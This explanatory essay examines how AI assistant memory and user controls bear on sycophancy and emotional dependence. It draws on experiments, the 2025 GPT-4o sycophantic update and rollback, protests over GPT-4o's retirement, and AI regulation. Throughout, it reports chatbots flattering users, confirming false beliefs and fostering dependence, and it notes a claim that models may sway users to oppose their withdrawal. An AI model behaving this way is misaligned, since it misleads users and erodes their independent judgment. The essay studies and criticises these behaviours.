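In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 adults in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, according to the paper's 2025 preprint.

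People who talked to the sycophantic version were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dilemma from the "Am I the Asshole" forum, read one reply, and wrote to the other person in the story. Half of those who read a sycophantic reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who read a critical one.

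People modestly preferred the flattering chatbot, rating its quality less than half a point higher out of seven than that of a chatbot told to disapprove. A tactful assistant that asked about the other person's side might have scored as well as the flattering one. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version, partly because people often took neutral answers as agreement.

They also found that sycophancy affected people in much the same way whatever their age, personality or familiarity with AI, which counts against the selection argument. If ordinary one-sided advice harms nearly everyone a little, the people who switch memory off probably bear close to a proportionate share of that harm. The selection argument is stronger for serious harms that fall on a few people, such as delusions or severe dependence.

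### Do they see it as harm?

In Cheng and colleagues' preprint, participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and they mentioned objectivity about as often for it as for the critical version. A warning label may not help much. People trusted a reply less when the researchers told them it came from an AI rather than a human, but it influenced their judgment just as much.

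*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, looked for harm in ordinary use, using 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. The researchers studied disempowerment, which they define as having false beliefs, making value judgments that aren't authentically one's own, or acting against one's values. A single conversation rarely shows what the user went on to do, so they mostly measured the potential for these outcomes, using Claude Opus 4.5 to rate each conversation.

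They then applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 older conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The table shows the rates from Anthropic's summary of the study alongside what users thought of such conversations.

| What could go wrong | Example | Severe potential | Approval when potential was moderate or severe | Approval when there were signs it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
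| False beliefs | Claude confirms that a user's colleagues are conspiring against him | 1 in 1,300 conversations | Above average | Above average |
| Borrowed value judgments | Claude declares a partner "toxic" and says to leave | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions against one's values | Claude writes a message to an ex, and the user sends it | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

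People who had sent a message that Claude wrote often regretted it, and some wrote "it wasn't me". If the woman sends her sister an angry message in the assistant's words and regrets it the next morning, she might well look for a setting. But people who had accepted a false belief mostly kept believing it, even after losing money or ending relationships over it.

This contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because the way the researchers identified cases produces some of it. They used regret as one sign that a user had acted against their own values, so low approval in those cases is unsurprising. They detected false beliefs partly from users saying that Claude had opened their eyes, which mostly picks out people who still believe. Someone who stopped believing a month later may never have told Claude. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

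### Does this keep them from using controls?

Neither team recorded anyone's memory settings, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it strongly supports the selection argument. Sharma and colleagues found that severely attached users, many of whom treated Claude as a romantic partner, wrote "memory files" with names, anniversaries and shared history to keep their partner the same between sessions. People who were building a memory by hand wouldn't switch one off, and if somebody else did, they could paste the file into the next chat.

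Anthropic also stresses that users seek these answers out, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and seldom push back. This finding is convenient for Anthropic, whose model gave the answers. It also fits the idea that the people most affected by such answers want more of them.

But people can protect themselves for reasons unrelated to sycophancy. The Americans surveyed by Kwesi and colleagues, who used chatbots for emotional support, were more likely to have deleted chats or opted out of training than the ordinary chatbot users in the UK survey. The countries and questions differed, so the gap may mean little, but it doesn't suggest that people who confide in chatbots neglect the controls more than others do. They have more to hide from a spouse or an employer, and someone who turns memory off for privacy gets less personalized advice even if she wasn't worried about flattery.

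Many of the people most at risk delete conversations, but this can leave the assistant's notes from those conversations in place. It is therefore plausible but unproven that people who don't recognize the harm won't use the controls that limit memory. Companies could test this by comparing the memory settings of users whose conversations show signs of harm with those of similar users whose conversations don't.

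### The protests over GPT-4o

Some users have publicly fought the loss of a model they were attached to. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until August 7, 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the following days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a friend or companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

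OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes how access then became more limited again. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. On February 13, 2026, it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice.

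Developers could still use some versions of GPT-4o through the API, the interface for building other software on OpenAI's models. The campaign was still going in October, when 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reported that OpenAI was about to withdraw the oldest of these versions. One supporter had proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that it wouldn't have to keep running GPT-4o itself. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), OpenAI will remove GPT-4o from the API altogether in January 2027.

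Wu notes that OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as less likely than GPT-4o to encourage "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". From the company's point of view, some users were campaigning against a protection. These users seem unlikely to turn off memory to make ChatGPT less of a companion.

But the protests don't show how common such users are. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and people post under a protest hashtag because they are upset. Nobody measured whether GPT-4o had harmed them. Some of the anger probably came from the ordinary dislike of losing a familiar tool. When OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-5.6 in November 2026, fans of that model complained that its replacement was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

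*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) takes the selection argument further, describing one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its withdrawal. This may be true of some users, but the argument is risky to rely on, because if objecting to the loss of a companion is treated as a symptom of that influence, a user who is simply content has no way to show it.

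### The autonomy reply

Adults may reasonably want an assistant that is warm and remembers them. People choose friends, therapists and hairdressers partly so they don't have to start over each time, and nobody asks them to justify it. One user in Lai's study wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to". Another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a Japanese user who had cried all morning asked to be allowed to choose the earlier model again.

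Outsiders can also misjudge what is harmful. In *Customizing Emotional Support*, Zheng, Gui and colleagues (2025) let 22 lonely people build their own support chatbots for seven to ten days. One young woman, who had grown up in a family that favored boys, told her chatbot to act as a mother who doted on her son and neglected her daughters. She played the son. Someone reading the log might have been alarmed, but the chatbot kept treating the daughters fairly, and she said that glimpsing another kind of family had comforted her.

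Automated judgments have the same weakness on a larger scale. Anthropic estimates that severe reliance occurs in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. If a system detected every such case and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest, it would still flag about 25 harmless conversations for each real case. A company that acted on the flags would mostly interfere with people who were fine.

Removing memory can also hurt people who benefit from it. A widower who talks to an assistant in the evenings would have to explain every time that his wife has died. Even people with similar needs want different things. In interviews, six of Zheng and colleagues' participants wanted to remove conversations with negative content, in most cases so that the chatbot wouldn't bring it up again. Six others wanted it to keep a full record, and one pointed out that real relationships include bad times. One participant wanted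 to block some memories temporarily and restore them when ready.

Zheng and colleagues suggest prompting users to reconsider before they delete painful memories, which might help them deal with the problem later. Deletion could also make the record more one-sided, since a user who removes upsetting conversations may remove the ones in which the assistant disagreed with her. But the study was small and short, all the participants were from Asian cultures, and the researchers didn't test whether any of these memory settings improved well-being.

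The autonomy reply is a convincing argument against taking memory away from people who want it. It is a weaker argument against leaving memory off by default, because users can still choose to turn it on. It also assumes that people know what they are choosing. A user can knowingly prefer a warm assistant with a long memory, but not one-sided advice that she thinks is objective, as many of Cheng and colleagues' participants did. The case for overriding her is much weaker if she has seen the same question answered with and without memory and still prefers the answer that flatters her.

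### Choosing in advance

Someone who wouldn't welcome criticism from an assistant during a family row may still want it on a calmer day. She could add a standing request to her custom instructions, such as "When I complain about my sister, ask what she would say." She could also limit her use to half an hour a day. Both let her decide before flattery becomes tempting, and nobody else has to judge what is good for her.

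Zheng and colleagues provide a little evidence that people will make such requests. They name eight of the 22 participants who asked their chatbots to speak freely, show emotion or stop being so polite. One wrote, "I just want to hear the truth". This count overstates the likely demand for criticism, because the setup page encouraged everyone to describe the chatbot they wanted, and some of the eight wanted a rude roommate to argue with or a partner in swearing. The requests also often failed, and the chatbots stayed more neutral and calm than these participants wanted.

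Good intentions alone seem weak against severe dependence. Sharma and colleagues describe some of the most reliant users, who kept returning to Claude after saying they meant to act independently. A time limit the user can cancel in two taps may do little more than a good intention.

Stricter commitments can work, but few people accept them. In an experiment in the Philippines, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers a savings account whose contents they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up. The offer raised the share of smokers who passed the test by 3 percentage points, and the effect lasted for at least a year. Smokers generally know that smoking is bad for them, so users who regard their assistant as helpful could easily be less likely to accept a binding limit on it. But a standing request for criticism should be more popular than the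 savings account, because it puts no money at risk.

A standing request that the assistant stores as a memory also stops working when the user switches memory off. She would lose the note that protected her along with the notes that made the advice one-sided.

### When a parent chooses

Parental controls avoid part of the selection problem, because a parent can act even if the teenager doesn't see the harm. In ChatGPT, a parent can manage memory on a linked teen account. But the parent has to know about the feature, set it up and get the teenager to link the account, so the controls only reach teenagers whose parents do all this.

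Experience with social media suggests that few of the people most at risk would choose protection. Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snap, told the US Senate in January 2024 that Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the United States. About 400,000 of them, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's through its Family Center. By Meta's count, 97% of younger teenagers had kept Instagram's automatic restrictions, which they need a parent's permission to loosen. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts families who set up supervision and the second counts teenagers who stayed within limits Meta had set. Still, protection that is on by default and needs a parent's permission to remove will cover far more teenagers than protection that a parent has to set up.

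The 2% may also leave out the teenagers most at risk. A teenager who confides in a chatbot because nobody at home is paying attention is probably less likely than average to have a parent who links accounts. This is a guess, and it could be wrong if worried parents are the ones who sign up. Parents can also use the controls in ways that hurt their children. A girl who talks to an assistant about her father's violence could lose a useful source of support if he controls the settings.

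### An illustrative calculation

The importance of selection is easiest to see with numbers. The ones below are illustrative, not estimates:

**Harm removed = memory's share of the harm × share of that harm borne by people who use the control × the control's efficacy**

Suppose memory causes half of the total harm, the people who use the control bear 4% of that half, and the control removes 60% of the memory-related harm to them. The control then removes 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.6 = 1.2% of the total harm. If the maker instead built the same protection into the default, and the people who kept that default bore 70% of the harm from memory, the protection would remove 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 21% of the total.

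| Input | Value used | What the evidence says |
|---|---|---|
| Memory's share of the harm | 0.5 | Unknown in real use. For sycophantic advice it ranged from nothing measurable to about 60% in tests of different models; for dependence it is probably small in typical users |
| Share borne by people who use the control | 0.04 | Unknown. It requires data that link memory settings to harm |
| The control's efficacy | 0.6 | Unknown. Switching memory off should remove most of memory's effect while it stays off; deleting one note may remove very little |
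| Share borne by people who keep a protective default | 0.7 | Unknown. It depends on who turns memory back on |

In this example, the default removes 17.5 times as much harm as the control, a ratio that depends only on 0.7 and 0.04. If memory caused only a tenth of the harm, the control would remove 0.24% and the default 4.2%, but the ratio would be the same. If the people who used the control bore 20% of the harm, perhaps because privacy worries had led many heavy users to switch memory off, the control would remove 6%.

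The 70% is at least as doubtful as the 4%, because selection also weakens protective defaults. People who enjoy being remembered have the most reason to turn memory back on, and they may be the ones it harms. If the people who kept the default bore only 30% of the harm, the default would remove 9% of the total. Most people who keep a default have no strong feelings about it, but someone who writes her own memory file for an AI partner does, and she might turn memory back on right away.

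## What can developers and regulators do that user controls cannot?

A user who writes her own memory file can undo a protective default in a minute, but only the developer can retrain the model. The developer can also change how the assistant writes notes and when it uses them, and test the result on thousands of conversations before release. Regulators can require some of this, though most current rules deal with data, interfaces or companion apps, and few cover assistants that side with users too readily.

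### The update that flattered everyone

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". That Sunday night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

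The cause was in the training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If the woman who fell out with her sister gives a thumbs up to an answer that takes her side, her rating can push the model towards siding with other users too, and her memory settings can't prevent that.

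Before release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. Cheng and colleagues found that individuals rate flattering answers more highly, and the same preference misled OpenAI even though the company was measuring it carefully.

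Memory had a smaller and less certain role. The update included changes meant to make better use of memory, and OpenAI thought each change in the update might have contributed. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. The company gave no figures, and the rollback removed all the changes together, so it is unclear how much memory contributed. OpenAI's statement is consistent with the later experiments, in which memory's effect varied greatly between models.

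OpenAI's first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to train the model away from sycophancy and to give users more control, including a choice of several default personalities. It argued that a single default can't suit 500 million people a week. That is a good argument about tone, since some people want warmth and others want brevity, but a poor one about judgment, because few people would knowingly choose an assistant that calls a bad plan good. A menu of personalities could also reproduce the sycophancy if the users who most enjoy agreement pick the most agreeable one.

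The rollback reached every user within about a day, including those who had never opened a settings page and those who liked the flattery. No memory control could have done this. But the rollback only returned sycophancy to its earlier level. The company had caused the problem just as quickly, with an update it didn't announce in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

### Which part of the system to change

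A developer can intervene in the model, in the notes, or at the moment when the system adds notes to the model's context.

| Measure | What it could reduce | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against sycophancy | Flattery in every chat, with or without memory | Notes that misstate what happened | The model may also resist users who are right |
| Changing what the system extracts | One-sided notes | Flattery from training and from the current chat | Longer notes that are harder to update |
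| Keeping some categories out of memory | Notes on those subjects | Other notes, and what the model can infer from them | Lost context, and errors in sorting |
| Switching memory off for some questions | The influence of notes on those answers | The user's own account in the current chat | Missing facts that matter |
| Leaving memory off by default | Notes about everyone who changes nothing | Notes about people who turn memory on | Repetition for people who would have liked memory |

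Training can address the widest range of sycophancy, because much of it has nothing to do with memory. But training is easy to overdo. Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that a developer that trained only for resistance to users could end up with a stubborn assistant that also ignores good sources. Even a well-trained model can give bad advice if the note about the sister leaves out the assistant's objection.

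Better extraction addresses that directly, and of the five it probably offers the most benefit for the effort. In MIST, notes that covered both sides of a conversation greatly reduced sycophancy without hurting recall. With such notes, the vegetarian user still gets suitable recipes, and the objection the assistant raised in March is still on record in June, without anyone having to change any settings.

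Switching memory off for some questions is the least tested idea. The system would have to recognize when a question asks for a judgment of the user's own conduct, such as whether she should skip a family wedding, and then withhold her stored opinions while keeping plain facts like her mother's illness. Opinions and facts often appear in the same sentence. Withholding personal details could also make the advice worse. In Kelley and Riedl's tests, such details usually made answers to open-ended questions about people's lives challenge the user more, so leaving them out could remove useful criticism along with the flattery. It would be sensible to test the rule on each new model before relying on it.

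After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let bad results on behavior block a launch. Such tests need to include memory. In MIST, GPT-5.2 rarely gave in to the user until it read stored notes, so a company that tested it without those notes would have seen almost no sycophancy.

### A rule the user sets once

Most memory settings let users either turn memory off entirely or clean up notes one at a time. *What should AI forget?* tests an option in between, where the user sets a rule about a whole subject once and the system applies it to every later conversation.

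The researchers first asked American chatbot users about times they had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten. They collected 179 incidents from 146 people. Some had written while distressed, sleep-deprived or drunk, and others had needed to share private details to get useful advice. The incidents involved 15 kinds of information: identifying details, health, money, legal proceedings, career-sensitive facts, sex and the body, romantic relationships, family, conflicts with other people, emotional vulnerability, negative self-image, traumatic events, stigmatized activities, ethnic and cultural background, and beliefs.

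The researchers recruited 50 more participants after the first 96 and found no new categories, so the list probably covers most of what such users can recall. It can't show how common these wishes are, because the survey accepted only people who had wanted an AI to forget something. It may also miss the notes that matter most for sycophancy, since people report what bothered them, and they are unlikely to be bothered by a note that quietly makes the assistant agree with them.

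Still, the list is broader than the sensitive topics that Claude leaves out by default, and its family category clearly covers the sisters' quarrel.

The researchers then built FENCE, a prototype that applies the categories. All 15 are ticked at setup, and users can untick any that they want the assistant to remember. A language model checks each message against those still ticked. When the woman mentions her sister in March, FENCE shows her which category it matched and keeps the whole conversation out of memory. It also deletes the conversation after 24 hours unless she chooses a longer period, keeps the chat in her history but out of memory, or lets the assistant remember it as usual. Until the chat is deleted, the assistant can use everything she wrote in it.

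A standing rule is a default that the user has had a chance to edit. Someone who clicks through the setup without reading gets full protection, because the developer has already ticked the boxes. Someone with firm views can change the rule or lift it for one conversation. Either way, the system makes the later decisions, which could number in the thousands each year. If the woman wants the assistant to forget family matters, perhaps because they embarrass her, its advice could become less one-sided as a side effect. She doesn't have to notice that a particular note is unfair or suspect that the assistant is flattering her.

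Fifteen people tried both FENCE and a version with ordinary memory controls, in varying order, using an invented story based on something they had wanted an AI to forget. With the ordinary controls, the researchers asked participants to assume they didn't want the information kept. Only three found the memory page on their own. Seven told the assistant to forget, which can fail completely, and two deleted the conversation.

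| Median rating | Ordinary controls | FENCE | People who rated FENCE better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding what memory does | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12 of 15 |
| Ease of use | 5.75 | 6.25 | 10 of 15 |
| Trust | 3 | 4 | 10 of 15 |
| Mental effort (lower is better) | 4 | 3 | 7 of 15 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in mental effort was not. Participants had less to monitor, but they had to think about which categories to protect and when to make an exception.

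A study of 15 people can detect a difference that nearly all of them feel, such as understanding why the system did or didn't save something, but it is much less useful for estimating how common anything is. Three of the 15 participants (20%) found the memory page, but the true share who would find it could easily be anywhere from 4% to 48%. The sessions lasted about an hour, so they can't show whether people would keep their rules after months of suspending them for individual chats. Participants could probably also tell which version the researchers had designed, and may have rated it higher as a result. The study did not measure sycophancy or dependence.

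Sorting errors could be the biggest practical problem. On 1,300 test messages, most of them synthetic, the best model tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, correctly flagged 94% of the cases that belonged in a category and wrongly flagged about 6% of those that didn't. About a third of its flags were still wrong, because most messages don't belong in any given category. If a category applied to only 2 in every 100 messages, roughly three-quarters of the model's flags would be wrong at the same error rates. FENCE itself used a smaller model, which could run on the user's own computer but missed 18% of the cases it should have flagged.

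Even a correct flag can keep useful information out of memory. One participant pointed out that a novelist would want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past. The participant also objected that one remark in a long-running chat could cause FENCE to keep months of unrelated work out of memory.

FENCE would have worked well for the wedding question. It excludes the whole conversation from memory, not just the sensitive sentence, so it would have kept out the March quarrel and probably also the woman's request for encouragement on a bad evening in April. But if she had asked for encouragement while working on a business plan, the assistant would still have saved that preference and could have applied it to questions about her family.

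### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the main laws that apply to assistants was written with memory and sycophancy in mind, and their reach differs a lot.

| Rule | Status | What it requires | Does it reach sycophancy or dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 25 (EU) | In force | By default, companies process only the personal data they need for each purpose | Indirectly, by limiting what the assistant stores |
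| Digital Services Act (EU) | In force | No manipulative interfaces on online platforms; a feed without profiling on the largest services | Dependence on social media, perhaps; private chats, mostly not |
| AI Act, Article 5 (EU) | In force | No manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm | Only in severe cases |
| Companion chatbot law (California) | In force | Disclosure that the chatbot is an AI, a plan for suicide risk, extra protection for minors | Dependence slightly; sycophancy, no |
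| Measures on human-like AI services (China) | In force since July 2026 | No excessive catering to users or inducing dependence | Both, but only in companion services |
| Digital Fairness Act (EU) | Proposed | An off switch for addictive features; no manipulative interfaces | Dependence in part; sycophancy, probably not |

The GDPR, Europe's general data protection law, comes closest to regulating the memory default. Article 25 covers how much data a company collects, how far it processes the data and how long it keeps them. A lot depends on how the company describes its purpose. An assistant has no need to keep a note about the user's sister if the purpose is to help word a letter to a landlord, but almost any remark might be useful one day if the purpose is to make all future answers more relevant. A regulator that insisted on the narrower reading could push developers to leave memory off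 or keep far less, but it couldn't use Article 25 to object that the resulting advice was one-sided. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package to cut compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

The Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to decide freely. The ban doesn't apply to practices that consumer law or the GDPR already covers, as Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains. It applies only to online platforms, which are broadly services that store users' content and make it public, so private chats with an AI assistant don't fit well.

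The Act also requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling. Lawmakers could write a similar rule requiring assistants to offer an unpersonalized chat. But people have to choose the unprofiled feed, so the rule adds another user control without changing the default. The share of people who choose that feed would help estimate how many would choose an unpersonalized assistant, as long as the count separated those who had seen the option from those who never found it.

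The AI Act's ban on manipulation covers what an AI system does to people as well as its settings, so in principle it could apply to an assistant's answers. The ban requires a purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique, a distorted decision, and significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. Flattery that a company trained in by accident may not meet the first condition, and slightly one-sided advice about a wedding would not meet the last. A companion app designed to talk lonely users out of leaving would be a stronger case. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the EU approved changes to the Act in June 2026. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* summarizes them as delays to some obligations, lighter duties for small organizations, and new restrictions on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material. None of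 these changes brings ordinary flattery within the ban.

California's law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship across several conversations. Memory could therefore bring a general assistant closer to the definition, although the law exempts bots that serve only purposes such as customer service or productivity. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled, and must have a procedure for suicidal users. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) argues that the laws in California and New York let users decide what form intimacy with an AI takes, and step in only for extremes such as suicide. That is slightly too strong, given the reminders, but it is right about ordinary dependence, since either law does very little for an adult who talks to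 an assistant every night instead of her friends.

China's rules go furthest. They took effect on July 15, 2026 (Chen, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they forbid "excessively catering to users", inducing emotional dependency and damaging users' real relationships. Providers may not design a service to replace real social contact. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must remind them that they are talking to an AI and show how long they have been using it after every two hours of continuous use. Users must be able to copy and delete their chat history, and the service must stop promptly when they ask to leave.

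The ban on excessive catering is the closest any of these laws comes to banning sycophancy, but it is vague about how much agreement is excessive. The fines are tiny for a large company, at most about $30,000 even when someone's life or health has suffered. But Latham & Watkins note that the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering a service, and that app stores must check for safety assessments before listing one. These measures probably matter more to a business than the fine.

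The rules' scope is a bigger weakness. They cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" (Xinhua, 2026) but leave out work assistants, education and customer service. Shi and colleagues describe people who start confiding in an assistant while it is helping them with a tense email. A law that sorts products by purpose will tend to miss these users, because the product they came to rely on was meant for work.

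### Europe's proposed off switch

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace its main law on unfair commercial practices. This proposal and the KIDS Act, a proposal on children's safety, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in provisions that create legal duties, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). The proposed Digital Fairness Act covers endless scrolling, autoplay, streaks and some interactions with AI. A leaked draft included AI systems that simulate a relationship to prolong use, according to 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026).

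The proposal mainly requires an off switch for such features. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission considered making companies turn attention-maximizing features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the digital rights group EDRi, expects a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing controls, irritated users and eventually a campaign to weaken the law.

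The experiments on cookie notices make that prediction quite plausible. Her argument from the Commission's consultation is weaker. She says 58% of respondents wanted people to opt in to addictive features, but that figure counts only respondents who already supported EU action. The Commission's worry about consumers' experience also applies more strongly to memory than to endless scrolling, because people who lose an assistant's memory have to repeat details such as their diet, a burden that losing an endless feed doesn't impose.

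Other parts of the proposal might do more about dependence. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision. A trick that keeps someone chatting could therefore be unfair even if they never buy anything. They also welcome the recognition that circumstances can make a person vulnerable, whatever their age or health. But the circumstance would have to be grave enough "to impair the consumer's judgment" (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026), so a bad month and a row with a sister might not qualify.

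The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some widespread breaches. These rules are still only a proposal and would apply 12 months after entering into force, so they can't change any assistant before late 2027.

### Would developers protect users from something users like?

Developers that profit from users' attention have a reason not to limit dependence. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* argues that when advertising or data sales pay for a service, its maker has a strong incentive to make it addictive. Subscriptions weaken this incentive because heavy users pay no more than light users and cost more to serve. But subscriptions don't remove it, because a subscriber who would lose a year of stored memory is less likely to cancel.

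In 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update because users liked it, then withdrew it within days even though some of them presumably still did. This suggests that engagement can lead a developer to release a flattering model, but that public embarrassment can outweigh engagement when the flattery is obvious. The effect of a stored note is much harder to see, so it is unlikely to draw public criticism, and a company could leave it uncorrected for years without meaning any harm. Rules requiring developers to publish sycophancy test results with and without memory would create some of that public pressure. None of the laws described above clearly requires this.

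A single protective default would also suit many people badly, including the widower who would have to explain his loss every evening. Campaigners such as Privacy International, in *Guides to LLMs*, rightly object that companies leave users to protect themselves with settings that may be hidden or missing. But switching memory off for everyone would burden users in a different way, especially those who gain most from memory. This is a reason to prefer better notes and standing rules about particular subjects to turning memory off by default, at least for adults. The reason is weaker for younger teenagers, who have less experience to guide their judgment and whose parents could agree to more memory.

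Rules about settings can also leave the model unchanged. A company could offer a prominent memory switch, neutral wording, prompt deletion and an honest list of everything it stores, and comply with every interface rule in Europe, while its model still agreed with nearly everyone. A law regulating the model's answers would avoid this, but regulators would have to decide what counts as good advice about a family argument. A company afraid of fines might also make its assistant refuse such questions or say only that there are two sides. Requiring tests and published results seems safer than requiring particular answers, because people could still debate what the results mean.

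### What only the user can do

Suppose the sisters later make up over the phone. The developer has no way of knowing, and the system's note that they are estranged is now wrong, even if it was written fairly. Only the woman can correct it, and an outdated note is easy for her to spot, unlike a one-sided one.

Users also know about exceptions that no category can anticipate. The novelist needs her character's trauma remembered, and a man caring for his father may want the assistant to keep a medical history that most people would want it to forget. The stricter a default is, the easier it needs to be to override. FENCE, for example, would be unbearable if users couldn't correct its sorting errors.

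Switching to another assistant is also a form of user control. In April 2025, people who disliked the new ChatGPT couldn't restore the old version themselves, but they could complain, wait, or use another company's assistant. Switching is easier for users who can take their saved information with them and delete what stays behind. The risk of losing users also gives a company some reason to fix its model before a regulator tells it to.

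Finally, the memory switch is useful even to people who never touch it, because outside researchers can use it to compare an assistant's answers with memory on and off. This test is crude because the developer can change the model partway through. But if developers removed the switch because few people used it, outsiders would lose one of their few ways to check whether memory makes a commercial assistant more sycophantic.
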